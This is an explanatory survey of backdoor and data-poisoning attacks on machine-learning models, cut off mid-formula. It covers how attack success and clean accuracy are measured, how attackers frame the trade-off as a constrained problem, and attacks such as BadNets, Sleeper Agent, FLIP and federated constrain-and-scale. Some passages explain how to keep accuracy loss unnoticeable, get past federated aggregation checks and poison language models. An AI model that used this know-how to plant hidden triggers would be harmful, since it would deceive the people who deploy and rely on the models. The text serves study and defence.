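# Backdoor success and main-task accuracy as joint objectives for attackers and defenders

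## What is a backdoor, and how are its success and its cost to accuracy measured?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model before deployment. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model gives the answers its users expect. When an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph, a phrase in a text, or something in the scene itself, such as the colour of a car.

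Attackers introduce many backdoors through the training data. Most of this research studies classifiers, which learn from examples that pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "truck". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. It does not check whether the labels are true, so someone who can insert or alter training examples can influence what the model learns. This is called data poisoning. The first poisoning attacks, against a system for recognising computer worms in 2006 and against spam filters soon afterwards, aimed to make the whole model useless, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working.

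Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with a detector for US traffic signs and 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the detector on the enlarged set. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for one trained on clean data. It classed 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classed it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

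Gu and colleagues use two imaginary networks to explain how one network can do both jobs while losing so little accuracy. One network classifies signs, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer lets the second network's output override the first's. A real attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the model's design, so the attacker has to find weights that make a single network do both. In the traffic-sign detectors, the researchers found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

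### Three kinds of attacker

What an attacker can do depends on which part of the model's development they have access to. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training set, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's weights. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning and in the supply of ready-made models. Together with data poisoning, these make three cases to consider.

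Some attackers control part of the training data, which developers often scrape from social media or pay crowds of workers to produce. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) assumes that an attacker's effort grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised, since each additional fake account has to be created and get past moderators. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, matters because a low rate takes less effort and is harder to notice. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a higher share of triggered images in the training data made the backdoor more reliable and also raised the error on clean digits.

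The attacker may control only part of each training example. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker can alter images but not their labels. The FLIP attack, which Dey and Islam (2026) describe in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, changes labels and leaves every image alone. They ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After they changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels, a poisoning rate of 3%, the model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen source class as the attacker's target class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

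**Control of some federated clients.** Federated learning is a way to train one model on data that stays on many people's devices. Google uses it to improve next-word suggestions in its smartphone keyboard. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method, and training proceeds in rounds. A central server picks a random group of devices, the clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data and returns the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, counting clients with more data more heavily, and adds the result to the shared model. This step is federated averaging:

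$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{c} n_c}\,\Delta_k^{t}$$

Here θᵗ is the shared model's weights in round t, Δₖᵗ is the change client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and both sums run over the clients in that round. If a round has only two clients, one with 600 examples and the other with 200, the first client's change gets three quarters of the weight in the average.

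An attacker in this setting has taken over one or more of the clients. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) assume that the attacker controls a compromised client's data and training procedure, can edit the weights before sending them back, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot change the server's averaging rule or the training of honest clients. In the paper's word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who could edit weights needed 8 compromised clients to make the backdoor work half the time, while one who could only poison data needed 400.

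Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrate on semantic triggers, which are features that occur in inputs without the attacker editing them. A model with such a backdoor might class every purple car as a bird, whoever took the picture. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are inputs altered to fool an unmodified model. A pixel-pattern trigger requires the attacker both to interfere with training and to alter the input, so the researchers rate it as strictly weaker than an adversarial example, which requires only the alteration.

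Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who supplies the finished model. A user pays an outside firm to train a model, or downloads one from a public repository, and receives only the weights. The supplier may have poisoned the data, changed the training procedure or set weights by hand. In this account, the user's only protection is to test the model on held-out data.

These threats are better documented in laboratories than outside them. NIST lists real cases of poisoning, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, but does not mention a planted trigger in any of them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models.

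### The two measures

Researchers score a backdoored model twice, once on ordinary test inputs and once on inputs with the trigger. The definitions below follow Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*. Main-task accuracy (MTA) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model f gets right:

$$\mathrm{MTA}(f) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : f(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{test}}|}$$

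Backdoor accuracy (BDA) is the share of triggered inputs, the set X*, that the model assigns to the attacker's target class yₜ:

$$\mathrm{BDA}(f) = \frac{|\{x \in X^{*} : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^{*}|}$$

Other papers most often call BDA "attack success rate" (ASR). *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) already used that term, and called MTA "standard test accuracy". Dey and Islam use CTA and PTA, for clean and poison test accuracy. Some labels have more than one meaning. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), "BA" means benign accuracy, which is MTA, while Lachnit and Karame use it for backdoor accuracy in one of their formulas. "Clean accuracy" usually means the poisoned model's score on clean inputs, but in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) it means a clean model's score.

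For example, a test set might contain 10,000 images in ten equal classes, one of which is the attacker's target. The second measurement uses the 9,000 images outside the target class, with the trigger added to each.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images classified correctly, of 10,000 | 9,200 (92.0%) | 9,050 (90.5%) |
| Triggered images assigned to the target class, of 9,000 | 90 (1.0%) | 8,550 (95.0%) |

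The poisoned model's MTA is 90.5% and its BDA is 95%. Its accuracy drop, the MTA of a reference model minus its own, is 1.5 percentage points. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) calls this difference the "clean accuracy drop". Anyone reporting a drop has to specify the reference model, because a drop from a clean model and a drop from an undefended but poisoned model are different quantities.

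The clean model has no backdoor, but it still puts 90 triggered images in the target class through ordinary error, which gives a baseline rate of 1%. A BDA of 95% is therefore 94 points above that baseline, and a defence that brought BDA down to 1% would have removed the backdoor completely.

The baseline depends heavily on which images are counted. *BITE* (2022), on backdoors in text classifiers, counts only test inputs whose true label differs from the target, as the example does. If an evaluator instead adds the trigger to all 10,000 images, including the 1,000 in the target class, and the clean model still classifies 920 of those 1,000 correctly, those 920 count as successes for the attacker. The clean model's score becomes (90 + 920) / 10,000, or 10.1%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that a backdoor still works on a tenth of the images, even though the model was never attacked.

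The baseline is also higher when the source and target classes are similar. Dey and Islam attack one source class at a time and use only its 1,000 test images. A model trained with clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A BDA of 6% would therefore be no higher than the baseline for dogs and cats, but about sixty times the baseline for trucks and deer. Not every paper reports a baseline, and a low BDA is hard to interpret without one.

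BDA depends on which predictions are counted as successes. The 2017 paper on targeted attacks counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than taking the model's top choice. BDA also applies only when the attacker wants one particular output. Gu and colleagues trained a detector to give any wrong label to signs with the trigger, and they reported its accuracy on those signs, where a low figure (1.3%) meant that the attack had succeeded.

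In federated learning a backdoor can also fade, because honest clients go on training the shared model after the attacker has gone. Lifespan measures how long it lasts. For a threshold γ and an attack that ends in round t₀,

$$\mathrm{Span}_{\gamma} = \max\{t : \mathrm{BDA}(f_{\theta^{t}}) > \gamma\} - t_0$$

If an attack ends in round 1,200 and BDA is last above 50% in round 1,500, the 50%-lifespan is 300 rounds. A temporary dip below the threshold does not end the count, because the lifespan runs to the last round above it. The threshold must be well above the baseline. *Neurotoxin* (2022), which presents an attack designed to last, raises it to 75% for tasks with two classes, since BDA would probably not fall below 50% even with the backdoor gone. On one of the paper's image tasks, the lifespan could not be computed because BDA stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds.

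### Why the attacker protects ordinary accuracy

An attacker gains nothing from a backdoor in a model that nobody uses. Gu and colleagues assume that the user sets a target accuracy and rejects any model that falls below it on the held-back data. The target might come from a service contract or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise assume that developers will not deploy a model if data poisoning makes it inaccurate. Lachnit and Karame note that the operator of a federated learning server may take low main-task accuracy as a sign of attack and investigate. NIST reports that attacks that degrade a whole model are usually detectable from the performance figures developers already monitor.

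The user cannot learn anything about BDA from those figures, because held-back test data contains no triggered inputs and a user who does not know the trigger cannot make any. The user normally cannot see the accuracy drop either, having no clean copy of the model to compare with. In the worked example, a user with a target of 90% would measure 90.5% and accept the model, unaware that a model trained on clean data would have reached 92%.

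Average accuracy can also hide a larger loss in a single class. Gu and colleagues tried a second trigger on their traffic signs, a sticker with a picture of a bomb. Average accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately would have had reason to suspect a problem.

### Constraints, feasible options and the Pareto frontier

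The attacker and the defender thus each have two aims that can conflict. Both pursue them partly through hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. Three recur in the research: the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights; the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step; and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. In federated learning, the server normally chooses these settings and sends them to every client, but a compromised client can ignore them.

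One way to handle two aims is to optimise one, called the objective, and put a limit on the other, called a constraint. The attacker seeks the highest BDA while keeping the accuracy drop from a clean model within a bound, ε_adv. The defender seeks the lowest BDA while keeping the accuracy drop from an undefended model within its own bound, ε_def. An option that satisfies every constraint is called feasible, even if it does poorly on the objective.

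Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has four ways to poison the model in the worked example.

| Option | Accuracy drop (points) | BDA |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 70% |
| B | 1.5 | 95% |
| C | 1.9 | 91% |
| D | 3.5 | 99% |

With a bound of 2 points, A, B and C are feasible, and B is the best of them. D has the highest BDA but exceeds the bound. If the attacker tightens the bound to 1 point, only A is feasible, and at 0.2 points none of the four is.

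Option C is a poor choice under any bound, since B has both a smaller drop and a higher BDA. The other three options, A, B and D, form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which neither measure can improve without worsening the other. The bound determines which of these three is the attacker's best choice.

A defender can also search for a frontier between main-task accuracy and resistance to backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this with an automated search over hyperparameters, measuring resistance as the smallest percentage of poisoned data at which BDA begins to climb rapidly. The settings they found raised that percentage three- to fivefold, with a minor loss of main-task accuracy. The hyperparameters that mattered most for accuracy were different from those that mattered for resistance, so the search could improve resistance without losing much accuracy.

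## How is the attacker's goal written as a constrained problem?

Lachnit and Karame write the attacker's goal in one line:

$$\max\{\,\mathrm{BDA} \;\mid\; \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{poison}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}\,\}$$

The vertical bar means "subject to". MTA_poison is the accuracy of the model trained under attack, and MTA_clean is the accuracy the same training would have produced without an attacker. The attacker fixes the bound ε_adv in advance and gains nothing by staying well inside it. With a bound of 2 points, an attack that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and one that lowers it by 1.9 are equally acceptable, so the attacker chooses the one with the higher BDA.

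The formula does not specify what the attacker can vary. In the federated setting that Lachnit and Karame study, the attacker controls the trigger and everything on the compromised clients. It sees the training settings that the server broadcasts, but not the honest clients' data or updates, or the server's rule for combining updates. It also cannot measure MTA_clean directly, because the clean model is never produced once the attack has begun. Lachnit and Karame assume that the attacker can estimate the effect of its own settings, for example by probing.

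The bound represents the largest accuracy loss that would not make the victim suspicious. For the user in the earlier example, who wants at least 90% accuracy where clean training would have given 92%, ε_adv is 2 percentage points. An attacker who does not know the user's threshold has to guess it, and a cautious one will choose a smaller bound.

### Limits on the poison and the trigger

Most papers also limit what the attacker can do, most commonly by restricting the poisoning rate. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker alter at most a fraction α of the training examples, typically about 1%. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models, instead fixes the exact number of poisoned examples.

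Other limits concern what a person could see. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, allow the attacker to alter a small share of the training images, changing each colour value by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The trigger, a small colourful patch, never appears in the training data. The attacker adds it later, in plain view, to the images it wants misclassified. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, limit the trigger itself, which may change each input value by at most a small constant. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, require that the trigger not change the true label. An attacker could put a sticker on a stop sign, because it would still be a stop sign, but could not paint over the whole sign.

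With several constraints in play, it helps to know which one is holding the attacker back. Optimisers call a constraint binding if loosening it would improve the objective. Souri and colleagues varied the number of altered images on CIFAR-10 and measured BDA on images from one source class:

| Altered images | BDA | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 24.7% | 0.01 |
| 100 (0.2%) | 49.8% | 0.02 |
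| 250 (0.5%) | 72.5% | 0.06 |
| 500 (1%) | 85.3% | 0.15 |

BDA more than tripled as the poisoning budget grew, while main-task accuracy barely changed. The budget was the binding constraint here, and limiting the accuracy loss to 1 point, or even 0.2, would not have changed the attacker's choice.

The formula contains a maximum, but few experiments search for it. Evaluators usually pick the examples to poison at random. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples the attacker poisoned. Across three backdoor tasks on a language model with 8 billion parameters, success ranged from 3% to 80%. Trying every choice is infeasible because there are about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 examples from 900 candidates, and testing each one means fine-tuning a model. A BDA measured with a random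 choice is therefore a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve with the same number of poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues' default objective includes only success, so their figures show how much the choice of examples affects success, but not how it would affect ordinary accuracy under a given ε_adv.

### The nested form for data poisoning

Someone who poisons data does not get to choose the model. The attacker chooses examples, the victim trains on them, and the training determines the weights. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as a two-level problem, with the victim's training as the inner level. Adding the accuracy bound gives

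$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathrm{BDA}(f_{\theta(P)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{MTA}(f_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{MTA}(f_{\theta(P)}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}},$$

$$\theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

P is the poisoned data, 𝒞 is the collection of poisoned sets that stay within the limits on number and visibility, and D is the rest of the training data. L is the training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and "arg min" means the weights that make it smallest. The second line describes the victim's training, whose result, θ(P), depends on the poison. To compare two candidate sets P, the attacker has to work out which model the victim would get from each. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation problem sits inside another.

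Souri and colleagues write their attack in this form, with two differences. First, the outer level replaces BDA with the loss on triggered images, computed using the attacker's label. This loss changes smoothly as the images change, while BDA jumps each time a prediction flips. Second, the outer level has no term for ordinary accuracy. The victim already trains for accuracy on data that is almost all untouched, and the attack leaves every label correct, so the inner level should keep MTA high. The small drops in the table above suggest that it did for their attack. Since the attacker does not know the victim's network, it solves the problem on a substitute network. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of each altered pixel through an entire training run, which is impractical for deep networks, so attackers use approximations.

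An attacker who supplies a finished model skips the inner level and chooses the weights θ directly. A malicious client in federated learning has only partial control over the weights, since it chooses its own update but not the averaged model.

The same nested form also covers attacks without triggers. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, the outer level is a weighted sum of two losses, one on ordinary data and one on the inputs the attacker cares about. For a backdoor, the weights favor a low loss on ordinary data. To describe an attacker who wants to ruin the model, the survey flips the sign of the weight on the ordinary-data loss and sets the other weight to zero. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) studies such an attacker, who adds points with labels chosen in advance and adjusts their features to maximize the loss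 on clean data.

A weighted sum and a bound on accuracy loss are not equivalent, though authors often switch between them. The weight determines how much ordinary accuracy the attacker can give up for a given gain in backdoor success. If that gain is large enough, an attack that lowers accuracy by ten points can score higher on the weighted sum, even though a bound of two points would rule it out.

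### From "approximately equal" to small constants

Many papers state the goal without numerical thresholds. Khaddaj and colleagues define it using the classification margin, a score that measures roughly how strongly a model favours a given label over the alternatives. They require two properties of a model trained on the poisoned data. "Effectiveness" means that it has a large score for the attacker's label on triggered inputs. "Imperceptibility" means that its score on clean inputs is approximately equal to that of a model trained on clean data. The definition doesn't specify how large the first score must be, or whether a loss of 3 points still counts as approximately equal. This was enough for their argument that a trigger is just one more feature in the data and can't be detected without making assumptions, but it would not be enough to rank two attacks. Newer papers still use this wording.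 *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes a successful attack as one that maximises success on triggered inputs and preserves performance on clean data.

Choudhary and colleagues replace the adjectives with constants. They start from a classifier whose error on ordinary inputs is below ε. A backdoored version f̃ has to satisfy

$$\Pr[\tilde f(x+\Delta) = y_t] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{atk}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[\tilde f(x) \ne y] \le \varepsilon + c$$

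Δ is the trigger, and the first probability covers only inputs whose true class is not the target yₜ. The constant ε_atk is the largest share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and c is the maximum loss of accuracy the attacker may cause. Both goals are now constraints and nothing is maximised, so an attack with 99% success is no better than one that just reaches the required level.

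The constants c and ε_adv play similar roles in limiting accuracy loss, but they use different baselines. Lachnit and Karame measure the loss from the clean model's actual accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues allow an error of up to ε + c, where ε is an upper limit on the clean model's error and may be higher than the error itself. Suppose that ε is 8%, c is 1 point and the clean model's actual error is 5%. A backdoored model with an error of 9% would qualify, even though accuracy has fallen by 4 points. The same model would fail under Lachnit and Karame's formula with ε_adv also set to 1 point.

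Choudhary and colleagues describe c as small enough to go unnoticed in the model's intended use. Their attack edits the weights of trained image classifiers. It succeeded on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and they report accuracy within 1.5 to 8.5 points of the clean baseline. A user who could compare the model with a clean one would probably notice the larger losses.

Symbols also differ between papers. Manoj and Blum write ε_adv for the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, while Choudhary and colleagues write ε_atk.

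### Four attacks and four bounds

The bound also affects how published attacks compare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has tested four candidates.

| Attack | Accuracy drop (points) | BDA |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 70% |
| Q | 1.8 | 92% |
| R | 4 | 97% |
| S | 7 | 99% |

Each attack has a higher BDA than the one above it and a larger drop, so all four lie on the Pareto frontier. The bound alone picks among them:

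| Bound ε_adv | Feasible attacks | Best attack | BDA reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | P | P | 70% |
| 2 points | P, Q | Q | 92% |
| 5 points | P, Q, R | R | 97% |
| None | P, Q, R, S | S | 99% |

The attacker, the victim and the data are the same in every row, yet the reported BDA runs from 70% to 99%. Two research groups with the same four candidates could publish 97% and 92% because one used a bound of 5 points and the other a bound of 2. A BDA figure without its bound is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous an attack is. Reporting the accuracy drop next to the BDA is better, but it still shows only one point on the frontier. A reader who knows only that R lowers main-task accuracy by 4 points and reaches 97% BDA cannot tell that the attacker could have reached 92% with less than half the drop.

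A small change in the bound matters only near the values where the answer changes. Any bound from 1.8 up to just under 4 points selects Q, while a bound of 1.7 selects P, whose BDA is 22 points lower. Measurement error can also change the selection. On 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss. An attacker whose victim has only a small test set can therefore use a looser bound than the victim might want.

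### When do the two objectives conflict?

The example assumes that more backdoor success costs more accuracy. That need not be so. If triggered inputs never occur in ordinary data, one function satisfies both objectives perfectly:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its BDA is 100% and its accuracy drop is zero. BDA and MTA are measured on separate sets of inputs, and their definitions don't require one to fall when the other rises.

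Very simple models can represent such a function. Take a classifier that answers "yes" when x₁ − x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose each input has a third feature, x₃, that is always 0 in ordinary data, like a corner pixel that is black in every photograph. If an attacker changes the rule to x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃, the classifier's answer doesn't change on any ordinary input. Setting x₃ to 1 adds 10 to a score that is at least −1, so every triggered input gets a "yes".

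Manoj and Blum measured this kind of slack with "memorization capacity", the number of separate groups of inputs, outside ordinary data, that a family of models can label in any way while still answering correctly on ordinary data. They considered two-class problems in which some model in the family makes no errors and the learner picks a model with the fewest training errors. In this setting, a backdoor attack that meets their definition exists exactly when the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, as it is in the example with the unused pixel. The capacity is zero for linear classifiers of this kind when ordinary data fills the whole input space, leaving no unused directions. Any shift in the dividing line then changes the answer for some ordinary inputs, so a backdoor must reduce accuracy.

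*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single poisoned example is enough to backdoor a linear model if the attacker knows a direction in which ordinary data has no component and places the example along it. The best classifier for the poisoned data then splits into two perpendicular parts, one fitting the clean data and the other fitting the poisoned example. Only the first part affects ordinary inputs, so the poisoned and clean models give identical answers on them. The poisoned example has to be large enough to affect the weights, and the paper does not examine whether a filter for unusual training data would catch it.

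The argument fails when the trigger occurs in ordinary data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photographs in the training set of ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else pushed the model towards "cat". But some ordinary photographs contain hats too, and for a dog in a hat, high MTA requires the answer "dog" while high BDA requires "cat".

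A rough calculation shows when this matters. Let q be the share of ordinary test images that show a hat and no cat, and suppose that the clean model gets all of them right. If the poisoned model calls a share b of them cats, accuracy falls by q × b. The constraint then becomes

$$q \times b \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}{q}$$

If q is 3% and the bound is 2 points, b can be at most two thirds. If pasted and real hats affect the model alike, BDA therefore cannot exceed about 67%. If hats appear in only 1% of the images, b can reach 100% and the bound no longer restricts the attacker. An attacker who uses a natural feature as a trigger, such as the green cars in the federated experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, therefore has a reason to choose a rare one.

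Even with a trigger that ordinary data never contains, the victim's training still has to find something close to the ideal function g from a limited number of poisoned examples, from which the model may learn too broad or too weak a rule. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the probability that the backdoor fails shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, while the accuracy drop grows at most in proportion to the poisoning rate. A few more examples would then make the backdoor much more reliable with very little loss of accuracy. The proof assumes that each example contributes independently to the total effect of the poison, but Muhamed and colleagues found that examples interact during fine-tuning, since some are redundant and others work better together. Their results ranged from 3% to 80% for a fixed number of examples, which makes an exponential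 rule based on the count alone doubtful, at least for language models.

Network size also matters, because the network has to learn both tasks. Lachnit and Karame found that backdoors could last much longer in a network with about 74 times as many parameters as their standard one, and attribute this to its greater capacity to learn the two tasks together. A defence can also create a conflict between the tasks where there was none, by ruling out the easiest attacks. Choudhary and colleagues wanted a backdoor that no efficient algorithm could find by inspecting the weights, so they had to hide the changes under random noise and keep the backdoor's signal weak relative to it. That requirement may account for some of the accuracy they lost.

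### Backdoors made from relabelled images

The conflict is hardest to avoid for an attacker who can change labels but not images, such as a contractor hired to label photographs. As Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, this attacker cannot plant a new pattern, so the trigger has to be something that real training images already contain. Test images come from the same population, so some of them will contain it too. If the model learns to give images with that feature the attacker's label, it will get those test images wrong.

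Earlier attacks of this type often exceeded 50% success only by lowering accuracy by more than 8 points, averaged over six image collections. The loss can also occur mainly in one class. When the FLIP attack moved images from a single source class to the target, mean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3 points.

Xu and colleagues reduce this drawback by searching for a better trigger. They train an image generator with a two-setting switch, and a second network that predicts the setting from a generated image. The generator is trained to make the setting easy to recognise, while a third network is used to keep its images realistic. All three networks also receive the image's class, which encourages the switch to control something unrelated to the class, often colour. The attacker then uses the second network to score the real training images outside the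 target class, and relabels the small share that look most like the "on" setting. To attack the finished model, the attacker runs an image through the generator with the switch on.

Xu and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this succeeds:

$$\mathrm{BDA} \ge 1 - \delta - d$$

The first quantity, δ, is the target-label error, the probability that the victim's model does not assign the attacker's label to a real image of the kind the attacker relabelled. The second, d, is the distribution mismatch between those real images and the generator's triggered images, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of images.

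To prove the inequality, let A be the set of images that the model assigns to the target class. By the definition of δ, an image of the relabelled kind falls in A with probability 1 − δ. The BDA is the probability that a triggered image falls in A, and by the definition of d it differs from 1 − δ by at most d, so it is at least 1 − δ − d. If δ is 3% and d is 5%, at least 92% of triggered images get the attacker's label. If d is 60%, the guarantee drops to 37%, although the true figure may be much higher. Because d is hard to measure for photographs, the inequality is more useful for showing what the attacker needs than for predicting the BDA.

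The inequality covers the objective but not the constraint, and Xu and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee about clean accuracy. For example, a useless model that assigned every image to the target class would have δ = 0 and a BDA of 100%.

A small δ itself reduces accuracy. The relabelled images are ordinary ones, and if they make up a share p of the population outside the target class, similar images make up about the same share of test images outside that class. The model gets a fraction 1 − δ of those wrong. With ten equal classes, it therefore misclassifies about 0.9 × p × (1 − δ) of all test images. When δ is close to zero, accuracy falls by at most about 0.45 percentage points if p is 0.5%, but the drop can reach 9 points if p is 10%. The actual drop depends on the rule the model learns and may differ from this estimate, but the calculation shows why the attacker needs a trigger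 that works at a very low poisoning rate.

In their experiments, the new attack exceeded 90% success with an accuracy drop of at most 1 point on datasets where earlier methods lost over 5 points or failed. Some of the trade-off remains, despite the paper's title. On CIFAR-100, cutting the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced success from 96.7% to 45.9%. On a set of photographs with several labels each, an older attack called CIB succeeded more often (87.5% against 67.5%), but the new one left a higher score on the ordinary task (93.9 against 91.8). An attacker choosing between the two would first have to settle on ε_adv.

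## How is the constrained problem solved in practice?

An attacker has to balance backdoor success, main-task accuracy and often a further constraint, such as producing an update that a federated server will accept. Ordinary training minimizes a single loss, so an attacker who uses it has to combine these aims into that loss. The earliest attacks added several losses together with fixed weights. Later methods adjust the weights during training, or keep the aims separate and search for many solutions at once.

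### Fixed weights

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set the pattern for federated attacks in 2018. Their compromised client trains its model on the loss

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

L_class is the usual classification loss. L_ano measures how unusual the client's model would look to the server, for instance by its distance from the shared model. The attacker picks α between 0 and 1 before training. The client then scales up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging, which is why the method is called "constrain-and-scale".

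L_class covers both backdoor success and ordinary accuracy, so α controls how much of both the attacker gives up to look normal, rather than trading one against the other. In the image experiments, the mix of training data set the balance between the two tasks, with 20 of the 64 images in each batch containing the backdoor feature. Training stops early if the loss on the backdoor images falls below a threshold, the only one in the method. A simpler variant without L_ano, "train-and-scale", worked better against servers that checked only the size of an update, but the combined loss gave a higher BDA against more sophisticated checks.

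*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses the same form of loss in a setting where an attacker controls 12 of the 51 machines sharing a training job. The second term penalises each weight for moving away from its starting value, relative to the distance the attacker thinks safe. The penalty is small within that distance and grows quickly beyond it. After training, the attacker moves any weight still outside the safe range back to its edge, which makes the range a hard limit. Baruch and colleagues advise using the smallest α that still plants the backdoor, and set it to 0.2.

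They tested the attack on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using a bright square as the trigger. The server either averaged the updates or used one of three rules meant to resist bad ones. Trimmed mean averages only the values nearest the median, Krum keeps the single most typical update, and Bulyan combines the two. The accuracy drops below are relative to models trained without an attack, which reached 96.1% on digits and 59.6% on CIFAR-10.

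| Server's rule | Drop on digits (points) | Drop on CIFAR-10 (points) | BDA on digits | BDA on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.1 | 0.5 | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 4.0 | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 0.9 | 7.1 | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 7.7 | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On digits, the accuracy drop stays below 1 point in every row. On CIFAR-10, the same α lowers accuracy by 4.0 to 7.7 points wherever the backdoor works well, so an attacker with a bound of 2 points would have to reject all three results. Baruch and colleagues argue that the loss probably wouldn't raise suspicion in someone who is training a new task and doesn't know what accuracy to expect. That may be true, but accepting the loss for this reason means setting the bound after seeing the result.

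The right weight also depends on the server's aggregation rule, so an attacker who does not know the rule cannot tell which setting to use. In another run on digits, with α at 0.5 and a wider safe range, BDA under plain averaging rose from 36.9% to 100%, but main-task accuracy fell under the other rules.

### Weights chosen during training

Some attackers cannot tune a weight at all. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider someone who slips malicious code into a machine-learning library that other people use. The code changes how the library computes the loss, but its author never sees the victim's data or the finished model. The altered loss is

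$$\ell = a_m\,\ell_m + a_b\,\ell_b$$

where ℓ_m is the loss on the main task and ℓ_b the loss on triggered inputs, which the code creates during training. An optional third term rewards the model for evading a defence. If the attacker fixes the two weights badly in advance, the model fails to learn one of the tasks, and the attacker has no chance to correct them.

The code therefore recalculates the weights as training proceeds. Each loss has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and training moves against it. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest weighted combination of the two gradients:

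$$\min_{a_m,\,a_b}\; \lVert a_m g_m + a_b g_b \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_m + a_b = 1,\;\; a_m, a_b \ge 0$$

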